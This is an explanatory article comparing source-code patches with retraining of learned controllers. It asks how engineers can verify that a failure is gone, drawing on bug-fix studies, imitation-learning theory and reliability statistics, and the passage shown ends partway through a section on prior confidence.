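# Retraining a learned controller versus patching source code: how to verify that a failure has been removed

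## How a program is patched and how a trained controller is retrained

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose outputs direct a vehicle, a robot or a software agent. It takes in data about the current situation, such as camera images and speed, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. Hand-written control code does the same job by following steps a programmer chose, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from training. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, or in a simulator, and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers (often many millions) that determine which output each input produces.

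Hand-written and learned controllers are repaired differently. When hand-written code misbehaves, an engineer can look for the faulty lines and correct them with a source patch, a change to the program text. A neural network has no faulty lines to correct, so its developers usually turn to retraining, changing the weights by training it again, either from scratch or from the existing weights (fine-tuning). After either repair, someone has to judge whether the failure is gone. This is difficult with ordinary code and harder after retraining, because several of the things an engineer would normally examine are no longer available.

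### A robot that must wait for a bus

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along the edge of the road. When a bus shows its stop signal, the robot must stop and wait until the signal turns off. One afternoon, it drives past a bus with the signal showing.

That event is a failure, one recorded occasion on which the system did what it should not. The failure class is much larger and contains every situation in which the robot would break the same requirement, whatever the reason. These situations may include rain, dusk, or a bus half hidden behind a van. A cause is the mechanism inside the system that produced a failure, and one failure class can have several. For example, low sun may wash out the red lights so that the robot never detects the signal, or the robot may detect the signal, stop correctly, and set off again too soon. Both failures look the same to someone on the pavement, but an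 engineer who removes one cause leaves the other in place.

A regression is something the old version did correctly and the new version gets wrong. If the updated robot waits for every signalling bus but now also sits for twenty minutes behind an empty parked one, the update has introduced a regression.

### Patching the written version

Suppose programmers wrote the whole controller by hand. The code starts a timer when the robot stops for a bus and lets the robot go after ten seconds, even if the signal is still showing.

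The engineer first tries to reproduce the failure by loading the afternoon's log into a simulator and running the program on it. If the robot passes the bus again, she has a reproducer, an input that triggers the fault on demand, and she can halt the program at any line and read every variable. Engineers do not always have a reproducer. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 repaired bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that 26.7% had none. All the bugs had been reported by syzbot, a Google service that continuously tests the kernel with generated inputs. Data races, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of parallel threads, almost never had a reproducer, because replaying the inputs in order does not recreate the timing.

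Next she locates the fault by working backwards. The wheels turned because a variable named "may go" was true. It was true because the timer had run out, and the line that sets it never checks the signal. She can read this whole chain in the source, though such a chain can be long. Bai and colleagues found that 10.3% of the kernel fixes lay outside the directory where the crash had appeared, and 4.2% lay in a different subsystem.

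Then she edits the line so that the robot may go only if the timer has run out and the signal is off. A comparison tool prints the lines that differ between the old and new versions, and a colleague reads them. In the kernel data, the median fix touched one file and changed five lines. Small edits can still be hard to get right, even when the programmer knows where to make them. Bai and colleagues also tested automated repair by language models on 80 hard kernel crashes. Given the exact files and functions to change, the models produced a correct fix for 2 of the 80. They worked without compiling and running their patches, which probably held them back. A short edit can also have a large effect, since other parts of the program may call the function she has changed.

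For that reason she runs the regression suite, the stored tests that every new version must pass before release, and adds the bus scene to it. If a test fails, she can again trace the failure to a line of code. When the company releases the new version, she can state exactly how its program text differs from the old one. She can also reason from the text about situations that no test has covered. For example, the robot cannot leave while the signal variable is "on", whatever the weather. But she cannot show by reading this code that the variable will be "on" whenever a real bus signals.

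### How often the patch itself is wrong

Patches to source code can be wrong too, so retraining should not be compared with an ideal patch that is certain to work. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* is a 2011 study of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over twelve years. Yin, Yuan and colleagues checked a sample of fixes for bugs found after release. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise from parallel execution, the share was 39%. Developers who had never before worked on the source files involved made 27% of the wrong fixes.

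According to a summary of the study on a software blog, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), almost half of the wrong fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security holes. The summary attributes wrong fixes partly to haste and partly to testers confirming that a fix works without looking beyond the specific problem.

These rates describe operating systems, which are large, old and heavily parallel, and they cover only bugs that had reached a released product. The rate for a robot's control program might be higher or lower. Other studies report lower figures, partly because they measure something different. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues searched bug databases with entries up to July 2009 for reports that developers had closed and later reopened, and read the comments to see why. In the Apache database, they attributed 1,977 reports to bad fixes and found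 another 830 that duplicated them, together 9% of all 31,201 bugs. This is a share of bugs, whereas Yin and colleagues give a share of fixes, and it omits bad fixes whose bugs were never reopened. In the Linux data of Bai and colleagues, at least 4.1% of fixes repaired another fix in the same collection. These figures are too different to average, but in every study professional developers with access to the source code regularly released faulty fixes.

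Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 security fixes in Linux that later needed correction. They found them by searching public records for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the collection shows how fixes fail but can't be used to estimate how often. Some developers had treated the symptom of a crash and missed its cause. Others understood the cause but didn't fix it everywhere it occurred. One patch, for example, corrected a flaw in several file systems but left out tmpfs, which had the same flaw. Others added a new error while removing the old one. In one case, the developer set the same variable twice and left an adjacent one unset, and the resulting information leak went uncorrected for 1,564 days.

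A patch to the delivery robot's code could go wrong in all of these ways. The engineer might lengthen the timer to thirty seconds, which treats only the symptom. She might correct the code for buses ahead but forget the separate routine for buses in the oncoming lane. Or she might write a new condition that keeps the robot in the road indefinitely if the signal sensor breaks.

Linux developers have routines for catching the regressions that follow a patch. Ruohonen and Alami (2024), in *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers*, studied regressions tracked with the project's dedicated tool, regzbot, and found that between 2021 and 2024 developers took less than a month on average to repair one. Once they had found a regression, developers could look in the source for the change that caused it.

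### Retraining the learned version

Suppose instead that the robot runs on a neural network. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system compactly. At each time step *t*, the robot and its surroundings are in a state *s*ₜ. The controller π, with weights θ, picks an action *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ), and a function *f* representing the world gives the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). A source patch rewrites the rule π in readable text, whereas retraining keeps the form of π and changes θ.

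The engineer can often reproduce the failure here too, because the network gives the same output, or very nearly the same, when it has the same images and weights. But she cannot then trace the wrong action back to a line of code that explains it. She can print every intermediate number in the network, and she can use tools that highlight which parts of an image most influenced the output. These tools may suggest that sun glare was to blame, and she has to choose a remedy based on that hypothesis.

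To fix the failure, she first collects cases by searching the fleet's recordings for buses with stop signals, perhaps staging some scenes with a hired bus, and simulating others. Even if she looks at every clip, she cannot list the situations that are missing. If she suspects glare but the actual cause was a new model of bus, she may have hundreds of clips with a low sun and hardly any of the new bus.

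People then label the clips, marking what the robot should have done at each moment. Each label can be inspected, and two labellers can check each other's work. In unclear cases, labellers have to decide what the right behaviour is, such as whether the robot should already brake while the signal arm is still swinging out. They are in effect writing a traffic rule, but it is spread over thousands of examples and not written down anywhere.

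She mixes the new clips with the old training data, because a network trained only on buses tends to lose other skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. She might decide that one example in twenty will be a bus clip. She can record and repeat this exact proportion, but she cannot calculate beforehand how a different one would change the robot's driving at a pedestrian crossing.

Then comes the training itself. The algorithm takes a batch of examples, measures the network's error on them with a loss function *L*, and works out for every weight in which direction a small change would reduce that error. In its simplest form one step is

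θ_new = θ_old − η ∇*L*(θ_old),

where ∇*L* is the list of those directions (the gradient) and η is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times. Throughout, the engineer can watch the average error fall, and afterwards she can subtract the old weights from the new ones. This comparison is as exact as the one she made for the source patch. It consists of millions of small differences, none of which belongs to buses alone, and no colleague can review it by reading. She may freeze part of the network and train only the rest, which shortens the list without making it any more readable.

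So she depends on evaluation. She runs a replay test, which puts the new version through the recorded or simulated scene of the earlier failure. She also runs the regression suite and a set of clips that she kept out of training. The equations above imply a limit on recordings. Once the new controller brakes earlier than the old one did, the robot is in a different place, and the remaining camera images no longer match what it would see. Testing this closed-loop operation, in which the controller's actions determine the situations it meets next, takes a simulator or a real street. The results are counts of passes and failures, including any negative flips, which are test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

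The engineer cannot see why a test passed. The robot may stop at the replayed bus because the network now responds to the signal, or because it now responds to any large yellow vehicle. Either network passes the replay, but only the first will stop for a white bus giving the same signal.

Releasing a retrained controller looks much like releasing a patched program, except that the new file contains weights instead of code. The release notes can describe the added data and the test scores, but not list the changes in behaviour, because nobody has such a list. Lu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from nearly everywhere in the home but lingers when it starts from the kitchen. Adjusting its weights to fix this may make it fail from the living room, because the same weights control it from every starting point. Retraining alone cannot rule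 this out.

### Releases that change code and weights together

Few real systems are entirely hand-written or entirely learned. In a more realistic delivery robot, hand-written code scales the camera images, one network scores how likely it is that a stop signal is showing, another proposes a path, and a hand-written rule blocks movement when the score exceeds 0.8. Such a rule is a runtime guard, written code that checks or overrides a learned controller while it runs. After the failure, the team might retrain the scoring network and lower the threshold to 0.6 in the same release.

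If the robot now waits for the bus, the result does not show which change was responsible. To find out, the engineers would have to test the old and new networks with both the old and new thresholds. The network and the rule also depend on each other in ways that comparing source code does not reveal. Somebody chose 0.8 to suit the old network. If the retrained network tends to give lower scores for the same scenes, the unchanged rule lets the robot go more often. Lu and colleagues point out that if engineers correct only the network's outputs, the error remains in the network and returns when someone reuses it elsewhere.

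The programs that train a controller are also hand-written code and have the usual bugs. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that 29% of 100 randomly chosen fixes to deep-learning code from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow introduced new bugs. Forum answers are a rough guide to what a robotics company would release, but a team that retrains a controller to remove a failure may also be patching its training code around the same time, and either change can go wrong.

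### Three things "fixed" can mean

A company that announces a fix may be claiming any of three things. The first is that the recorded failure no longer occurs, so the robot would wait if it were put back in that afternoon's scene. The second is that the whole class of failure no longer occurs, so the robot waits for every bus showing a stop signal, regardless of the lighting, the street or the cause of the earlier mistake. The third is that the fix has not broken anything that worked before.

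Gu and colleagues judge a fix to an ordinary program by its coverage and its disruption. Let *T* be the set of inputs on which the old program breaks the requirement. The engineer knows at least one member of *T*, the recorded failure. The fix's coverage is the part of *T* that the new program handles correctly. Its disruption is the set *B* of inputs outside *T* on which the new program deviates from the intended behaviour. An ideal fix covers all of *T* and leaves *B* empty. According to Gu and colleagues, programmers usually rerun only the input they know and often move on if no error appears.

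One bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, went through all three stages. Rhino did not support a special method for handling calls to undefined functions. The programmer's first fix worked for only some of the inputs that triggered the bug. It skipped one mode of calling, and above it he had written, "no idea what to do if it's a TAIL_CALL". His second fix covered all of those inputs but introduced new bugs and failed the regression tests. The third resolved the bug and passed the tests. The final patch was less than 100 lines long and took three months to produce.

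For a learned controller, the inputs are starting situations. Lu and colleagues divide these into situations where the controller succeeds and situations where it fails, and they require a repaired controller to still succeed wherever it did before. This is the third claim, and it is independent of the other two. For example, a robot that never leaves its depot will not pass a signalling bus again, in that afternoon's scene or any other, but it will also no longer deliver parcels.

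The claims also need different evidence. One replay can support the first, at least for that scene as the simulator renders it. The second concerns a set of situations that nobody can list in full, so even a thousand successful replays of the same scene add almost no support for it. The third covers everything else the robot does. Even for ordinary programs, Gu and colleagues had no complete record of correct behaviour to compare against, so they used the project's test suite and the old version of the program instead. This method misses any regression that neither of these exposes.

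## Why retraining cannot promise to remove a particular failure

After retraining on enough bus clips, the delivery robot may well wait for every signalling bus. But the engineer has no argument that it must, whereas she could make one for a patched program by reading the code. Several properties of training make it uncertain whether the failure is gone, or whether everything else still works. Researchers have found partial remedies for all of them.

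### Training lowers an average

Training reduces the loss averaged over all examples. Suppose the robot's training set holds 1,000,000 camera frames, of which 100 belong to the failure class, and the network has a loss of 5 on each of the 100. With the common logarithmic loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct action, a loss of 5 means *p* is below 1%. The 100 frames add 100 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005 to the average, so eliminating their loss would lower the average by 0.0005. Training can achieve about the same reduction by lowering the loss on every other frame by about 0.0005 and leaving the loss on the failure frames unchanged.

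The engineer now collects 2,000 more frames of the same kind. The failure class makes up 2,100 of 1,002,000 frames, or about 0.21%. If the network still has a loss of 5 on all of them, they add about 0.0105 to the average, 21 times as much as before, so training pushes the network much harder towards stopping for buses. But training still doesn't require the loss on any bus frame to fall below a given value. If the network handles 2,000 of these frames almost perfectly and gets the other 100 badly wrong, they add about 0.0005 to the average, the same as before she collected the new frames. Giving each bus frame more weight works like adding copies of it, so it doesn't set a limit either. To impose one, she would need a provable repair method, which changes the network so that a stated property is guaranteed on stated inputs.

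A network with more weights than training examples can often avoid this trade by fitting every example, which brings the loss on each bus frame to zero along with the average. But a perfect fit to the training examples doesn't determine what the network does on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, analyse a simplified network with a random first layer and a trained second one. Once it has at least as many neurons as examples, some setting of the weights reproduces every training label exactly. They then shifted all the test inputs by a small fixed amount, chosen to harm one particular network. Its error roughly tripled, while the error of a network with a different random first layer, which had been just as accurate before, hardly changed. Because the shift was chosen to do damage, the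 tripling doesn't show how much error would rise in ordinary use. Still, a network that fits all 2,100 bus frames can fail on the next bus, which will produce a different frame.

### The same weights serve every situation

Since buses and pedestrian crossings share the same weights, a correction for one also affects the other. Suppose one training step uses only bus frames and changes the weights by −η∇*L*_bus. For a small step, the loss on a frame of a pedestrian crossing then changes by about

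−η ∇*L*_bus · ∇*L*_crossing.

Training the robot on buses also makes it better at crossings if the gradients for buses and crossings point in similar directions, and worse if they point in opposing directions. Its performance at crossings stays the same only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and ordinary training does nothing to make the gradient for buses perpendicular to the gradients for everything else the robot can do.

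The extreme result is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues draw on their experience at Google to describe a broader problem, which they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers change the distribution of one input, the network may come to use all its other inputs differently. Changes to learning settings, sampling methods or the selection of data can have the same effect, including when an engineer adds bus clips to the training data. She could instead leave the old network unchanged and train a small second model to correct its output, but Sculley and colleagues warn that such corrections accumulate until improving any one component makes the whole system worse. They offer no measurements, but their warning applies to any team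 that fixes a controller one failure at a time.

The engineer already keeps the old data in the mix, which is the usual defence. According to Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, this avoids the drop in overall accuracy, but retraining still causes negative flips. Their own remedy is to blend the two sets of weights:

θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new.

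In tests on text classifiers, blending reduced the flips and usually kept the accuracy gained by retraining. But a larger α preserves more of the old behaviour, including the behaviour the engineer wants to remove, and at α = 1 the robot drives past the bus again.

She can also take smaller steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds how much a single step can change the log probability that a network gives to a correct answer from its old task. The bound has the form *C*₁η‖*g*‖ + *C*₂η²‖*g*‖², where *g* is the gradient on the new data, so a small step with a small gradient does little damage. But the bound requires the inputs, the weights and certain derivatives to stay within limits, and it covers only one step, while a retraining run takes thousands. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) reports that even an accurate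 first-order model, the kind of approximation used above for the pedestrian crossing, fails to predict forgetting over a whole run. So the engineer cannot predict what the robot will have lost by the end of the run by adding up the estimated effects of single steps.

Checking every old training example would not rule out forgetting either. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) splits forgetting into three terms. The first is the increase in the final model's loss on the stored examples of an earlier task. The other two measure the gap in loss between stored examples and fresh ones from the same task, once just after the model learned the task and once at the end. A retrained robot could handle every stored crossing as well as before and still do worse at new ones, because that gap has widened.

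Some learners could, in principle, avoid forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as the loss of information from the previous state during an update, and proves that exact Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of every hypothesis in light of new data, loses none. But nobody can do that calculation exactly for a network with millions of weights. In the settings studied in the paper, learning was most efficient with an intermediate amount of forgetting, so a developer who suppresses all forgetting may also make the network slower to learn the fix.

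### Networks with equal scores can behave differently

The engineer can catch a network that has merely fitted its training frames by testing it on clips she kept out of training. D'Amour and colleagues treat a good result on such a held-out test as a kind of contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same held-out score. In that case, the engineer cannot tell from the score which of those networks she has.

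One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and only this rate can be estimated from the early data. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. Both fit the first weeks equally well, and more data from those weeks would not separate them. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second.

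D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict whether it would do better on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the images on average.

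The problem remained when training started from a shared, already trained network. Researchers fine-tuned a larger image classifier 30 times from the same weights, and the versions again differed far more on some distorted images than on the standard test. Ten networks that detect eye disease differed only in how fine-tuning began, yet their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. An engineer who retrained the delivery robot twice with the same bus clips could likewise get two controllers that have equal scores but treat an unfamiliar bus differently.

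She can respond with stress tests, which check a required behaviour directly. If she thinks of white buses, she can test each network on them and reject any that fails. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such tests, and their results suggest that requiring the right behaviour need not lower the ordinary score, since one of the equally good networks may already have it. But each stress test covers only what its designer thought of. In the image experiments, the copies that did well on one kind of distortion did not reliably do well on another.

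### A cue that merely accompanies the right action

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, the network brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts braking, because its own braking is what turns on the light. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to use the pedestrians in view instead, and it drives well.

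The dashboard light is an invented example, but driving data contain many similar cues. A driver's action affects what the camera and speedometer record a moment later, and she is usually still doing the same thing by then, so any trace of the previous action predicts the current one. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous move in a corner of the screen in the video game Pong, the network predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse. They also reproduce Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions had a better validation perplexity than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and collided more often on average, though the collision counts varied widely.

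The delivery robot could go wrong in this way after retraining. In most of the new clips, the cars ahead have also stopped for the bus. A network that stops because the car ahead has stopped will get nearly every label right, both on these clips and on held-out clips from the same busy streets. Another 2,000 clips from those streets would only reinforce the pattern, and the robot would then fail when the bus is the only other vehicle on the road. More demonstrations sometimes help. De Haan and colleagues found that in some tasks, a network given a misleading cue caught up with one trained without it after many more demonstrations, but in other tasks it never did.

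Their solution is to intervene. They train one network that can operate with any subset of its input variables, which makes 2ⁿ candidate controllers for *n* variables. They then choose among the candidates by asking an expert what to do in the situations where they disagree most, or by letting candidates run and comparing the results. The second method means that some wrong candidates will drive. For the robot, the equivalent intervention would be to stage a scene with a signalling bus and no other traffic. This is probably the most useful remedy for an engineer who already suspects a particular cue. It helps less with a cue she hasn't noticed, because the derivation assumes that the scene is already divided into separate variables, such as a light and a pedestrian, and a camera supplies only pixels.

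### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A robot's own actions can also take it into situations that its training data doesn't cover well. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a controller learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings alone. If the expert always drives in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain only images from there. A small steering error takes the robot slightly to one side, where the images are less like the recorded ones and another error is more likely.

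Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on this compounding error that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier the same year. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice at one step, measured in the situations the expert meets. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a run of *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Then

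*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* appears because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would be only 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that for some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

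In such tasks, more recordings of good driving may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track from which the kart can fall. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were very similar and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The learner often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had never seen the expert.

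Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the situations that the learner itself reaches. The developers first train the controller on the expert's recordings. The controller then drives, and the expert labels each point along its route with what she would have done there. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. At the end, they keep the version that does best in validation. With one lap of new data per round, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

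DAgger comes with a theorem. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the controllers satisfies

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε_*N* + O(1).

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, and ε_*N* is the lowest average loss that any single controller could achieve over all *N* rounds of data. The O(1) term does not grow with *T*. If the expert can recover quickly from mistakes, *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

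The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The basic version also assumes unlimited driving in every round. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, notes that the bounds rest on these assumptions and do not guarantee performance with finite data. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that in practice, when control keeps switching between the learner and a human expert, the machine oscillates and the expert finds it hard to give sensible corrections.

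Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not rule out driving past a signalling bus, because it bounds the expected total cost, which is again an average. If the robot meets such a bus on one trip in 10,000 and spends ten steps driving past it, at the maximum cost of 1 per step, that adds 0.001 to the expected cost of a trip. A robot that ignored every signalling bus could still satisfy the bound, because the constant in the bound can be large enough to allow the extra 0.001.

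### Newer results on compounding error

Theorists disagree about how much of this error is unavoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attribute much of the quadratic growth to how earlier work analysed cloning. They assume a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same policy at every step, drawn from a class that contains the expert's policy. If training then minimises the logarithmic loss, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as with DAgger. Without further assumptions, no method that keeps querying the expert can improve on this in general. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

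Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results require the learner to match the expert more exactly than it can when actions, such as steering angles, are continuous. They construct systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly. Even there, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the expert's data can make errors in operation that exceed its errors on that data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 10% a step, for example, is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The proof relies on two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's data, where copying the expert closely enough in one makes the other unstable.

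The same work lists ways to avoid the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices prevent it. In action chunking, the controller executes a short sequence of actions before taking in new observations. This works if the system is stable without feedback. If it isn't, developers can add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so the recordings include recoveries from small disturbances. The proof for noise requires that the expert can stabilize the system. Neither practice needs repeated queries to the expert. On a simulated humanoid, noise worked more reliably than DAgger, which was hampered by the poor runs of its early controllers.

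There is still evidence for using data from the learner's own states in other settings. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies the control of a plasma, a gas of charged particles, where errors grow exponentially under cloning. The growth is only polynomial if the loss is small on the states the learner produces and the learned control varies smoothly in space. How badly errors compound therefore depends on the kind of action, the stability of the machine and the situations in the data. For a robot on a street, an engineer may know the kind of action but have only a rough idea of the other two.

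### What the theory leaves open

None of these results gives the probability that a retrained controller will repeat its failure. A tight bound means that some task reaches it, but a mathematician may have constructed that task to do so. The size of the damage depends on quantities such as *u* and ε_*N*, which nobody can calculate in advance for a large network on public roads. Ross and colleagues' kart stopped falling off its track after 15 laps of training, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

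Retraining may therefore remove the target failure nearly every time or only rarely, even though it comes with no guarantee. The engineer has to test her robot to find out which is closer to the truth, and she needs to know how many encounters with signalling buses would be enough.

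## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is gone

Suppose the old robot drove past a signalling bus once in every 2,000 encounters on average. The engineer retrains it, and the new version waits properly in all of its next 3,000 encounters. A robot whose retraining had changed nothing would do the same about 22% of the time, so this result is not convincing evidence that the failure is gone.

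### The chance that an unrepaired robot passes

Let *p* be the probability that the robot fails at any one encounter. Assume that *p* stays the same throughout and that no encounter influences another. The robot gets through one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1/2,000 and *n* = 3,000, this is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.22.

To find how long a clean record has to be, the engineer decides how much luck she will tolerate, commonly 5%, and sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

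*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if *n* encounters produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Her 3,000 encounters give a bound of 1 in 1,000, which is higher than the old rate of 1 in 2,000. She needs about 6,000 encounters without a failure to exclude the old rate, and about 60,000 to show a tenfold improvement, to below 1 in 20,000.

If the robot fails once during the longer test, she can continue, but she needs about 95,000 encounters in total. When the expected number of failures is *m*, the chance of seeing at most one is about e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). This falls to 5% at *m* ≈ 4.74, and 4.74 × 20,000 is about 95,000.

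| Failures during the test | Encounters to show a rate below 1 in 2,000 | Encounters to show a rate below 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 12,600 | 126,000 |

Good repairs can also fail these tests. A robot whose failure rate has dropped tenfold, to 1 in 20,000 encounters, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 6,000. To have an 80% chance of completing 60,000 encounters without a failure, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 270,000.

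It also matters whether the encounters are independent. If the robot meets the same 40 buses 150 times each, it has 6,000 encounters but with only 40 buses. If the failure depends on the model of bus, the relevant bound is closer to 3/40, so up to 7.5% of buses might still trigger it. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

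### Comparing the record before and after

The figure of 6,000 assumes that the old version's true failure rate was 1 in 2,000. The engineer has seen only one failure, which is compatible at 95% confidence with any rate from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 also tends to be too high, because she would not have retrained the robot without a failure, so the period before retraining was certain to include one.

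A fairer comparison allows for luck in both periods. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, in which a robot with failure rate λ has *k* failures in *E* encounters with probability

e^(−λ*E*)(λ*E*)ᵏ / *k*!.

Here *E* is the exposure, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. If the two versions have the same failure rate, each failure in the combined record falls in the old version's period with probability *E*_old / (*E*_old + *E*_new), whatever the rate is. If the old version failed once in 2,000 encounters and the new one never failed in 6,000, that probability is 2,000/8,000, or 25%. It drops to 5% only after 38,000 clean encounters. Most of the extra testing is needed because she knows so little about the old version. If it had failed 10 times in 20,000 encounters, which is the same rate, about 7,000 clean encounters would have been enough.

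Failure counts mean very little without the number of encounters. Suppose a fleet had four failures last month and one this month. If both months had the same number of encounters, an unchanged robot would do at least this well in the second month about 19% of the time. If school holidays instead cut the encounters from 8,000 to 2,000, the failure rate was one per 2,000 encounters in both months.

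Exposure can be hard to count. If the robot's software logs an encounter only when it detects a bus signal, the log will show neither an encounter nor a failure when it misses one. Someone has to find the buses another way, such as by reviewing a sample of video.

The log also needs to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that must raise an alarm in unsafe driving conditions. It finds that a log that doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. In the robot's log, four "bus errors" might be four needless stops or four failures to stop for a bus with its signals on.

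### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. It started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

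That is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing it, and raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known exactly, but they point out that it is an estimate and that allowing for this would require still more driving, for the same reason that the engineer needs 38,000 encounters instead of 6,000.

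More frequent events take fewer miles to test. Driving 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would match the human rate for such crashes. A member of a system-safety mailing list made a similar point, and Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the comparison holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving.

An engineer who retrains a controller may have to restart the mileage count with every release. A company that updates its cars every few weeks will never drive 275 million miles on one version, so it matters whether the engineer can also use other evidence, such as her confidence before the test or the previous version's record.

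### Confidence from before the test

The 95% in the rule of three means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the robot is good enough. To calculate that, the engineer has to estimate how likely the robot was to be good enough before the test, then use Bayes' theorem to update the estimate with the results.

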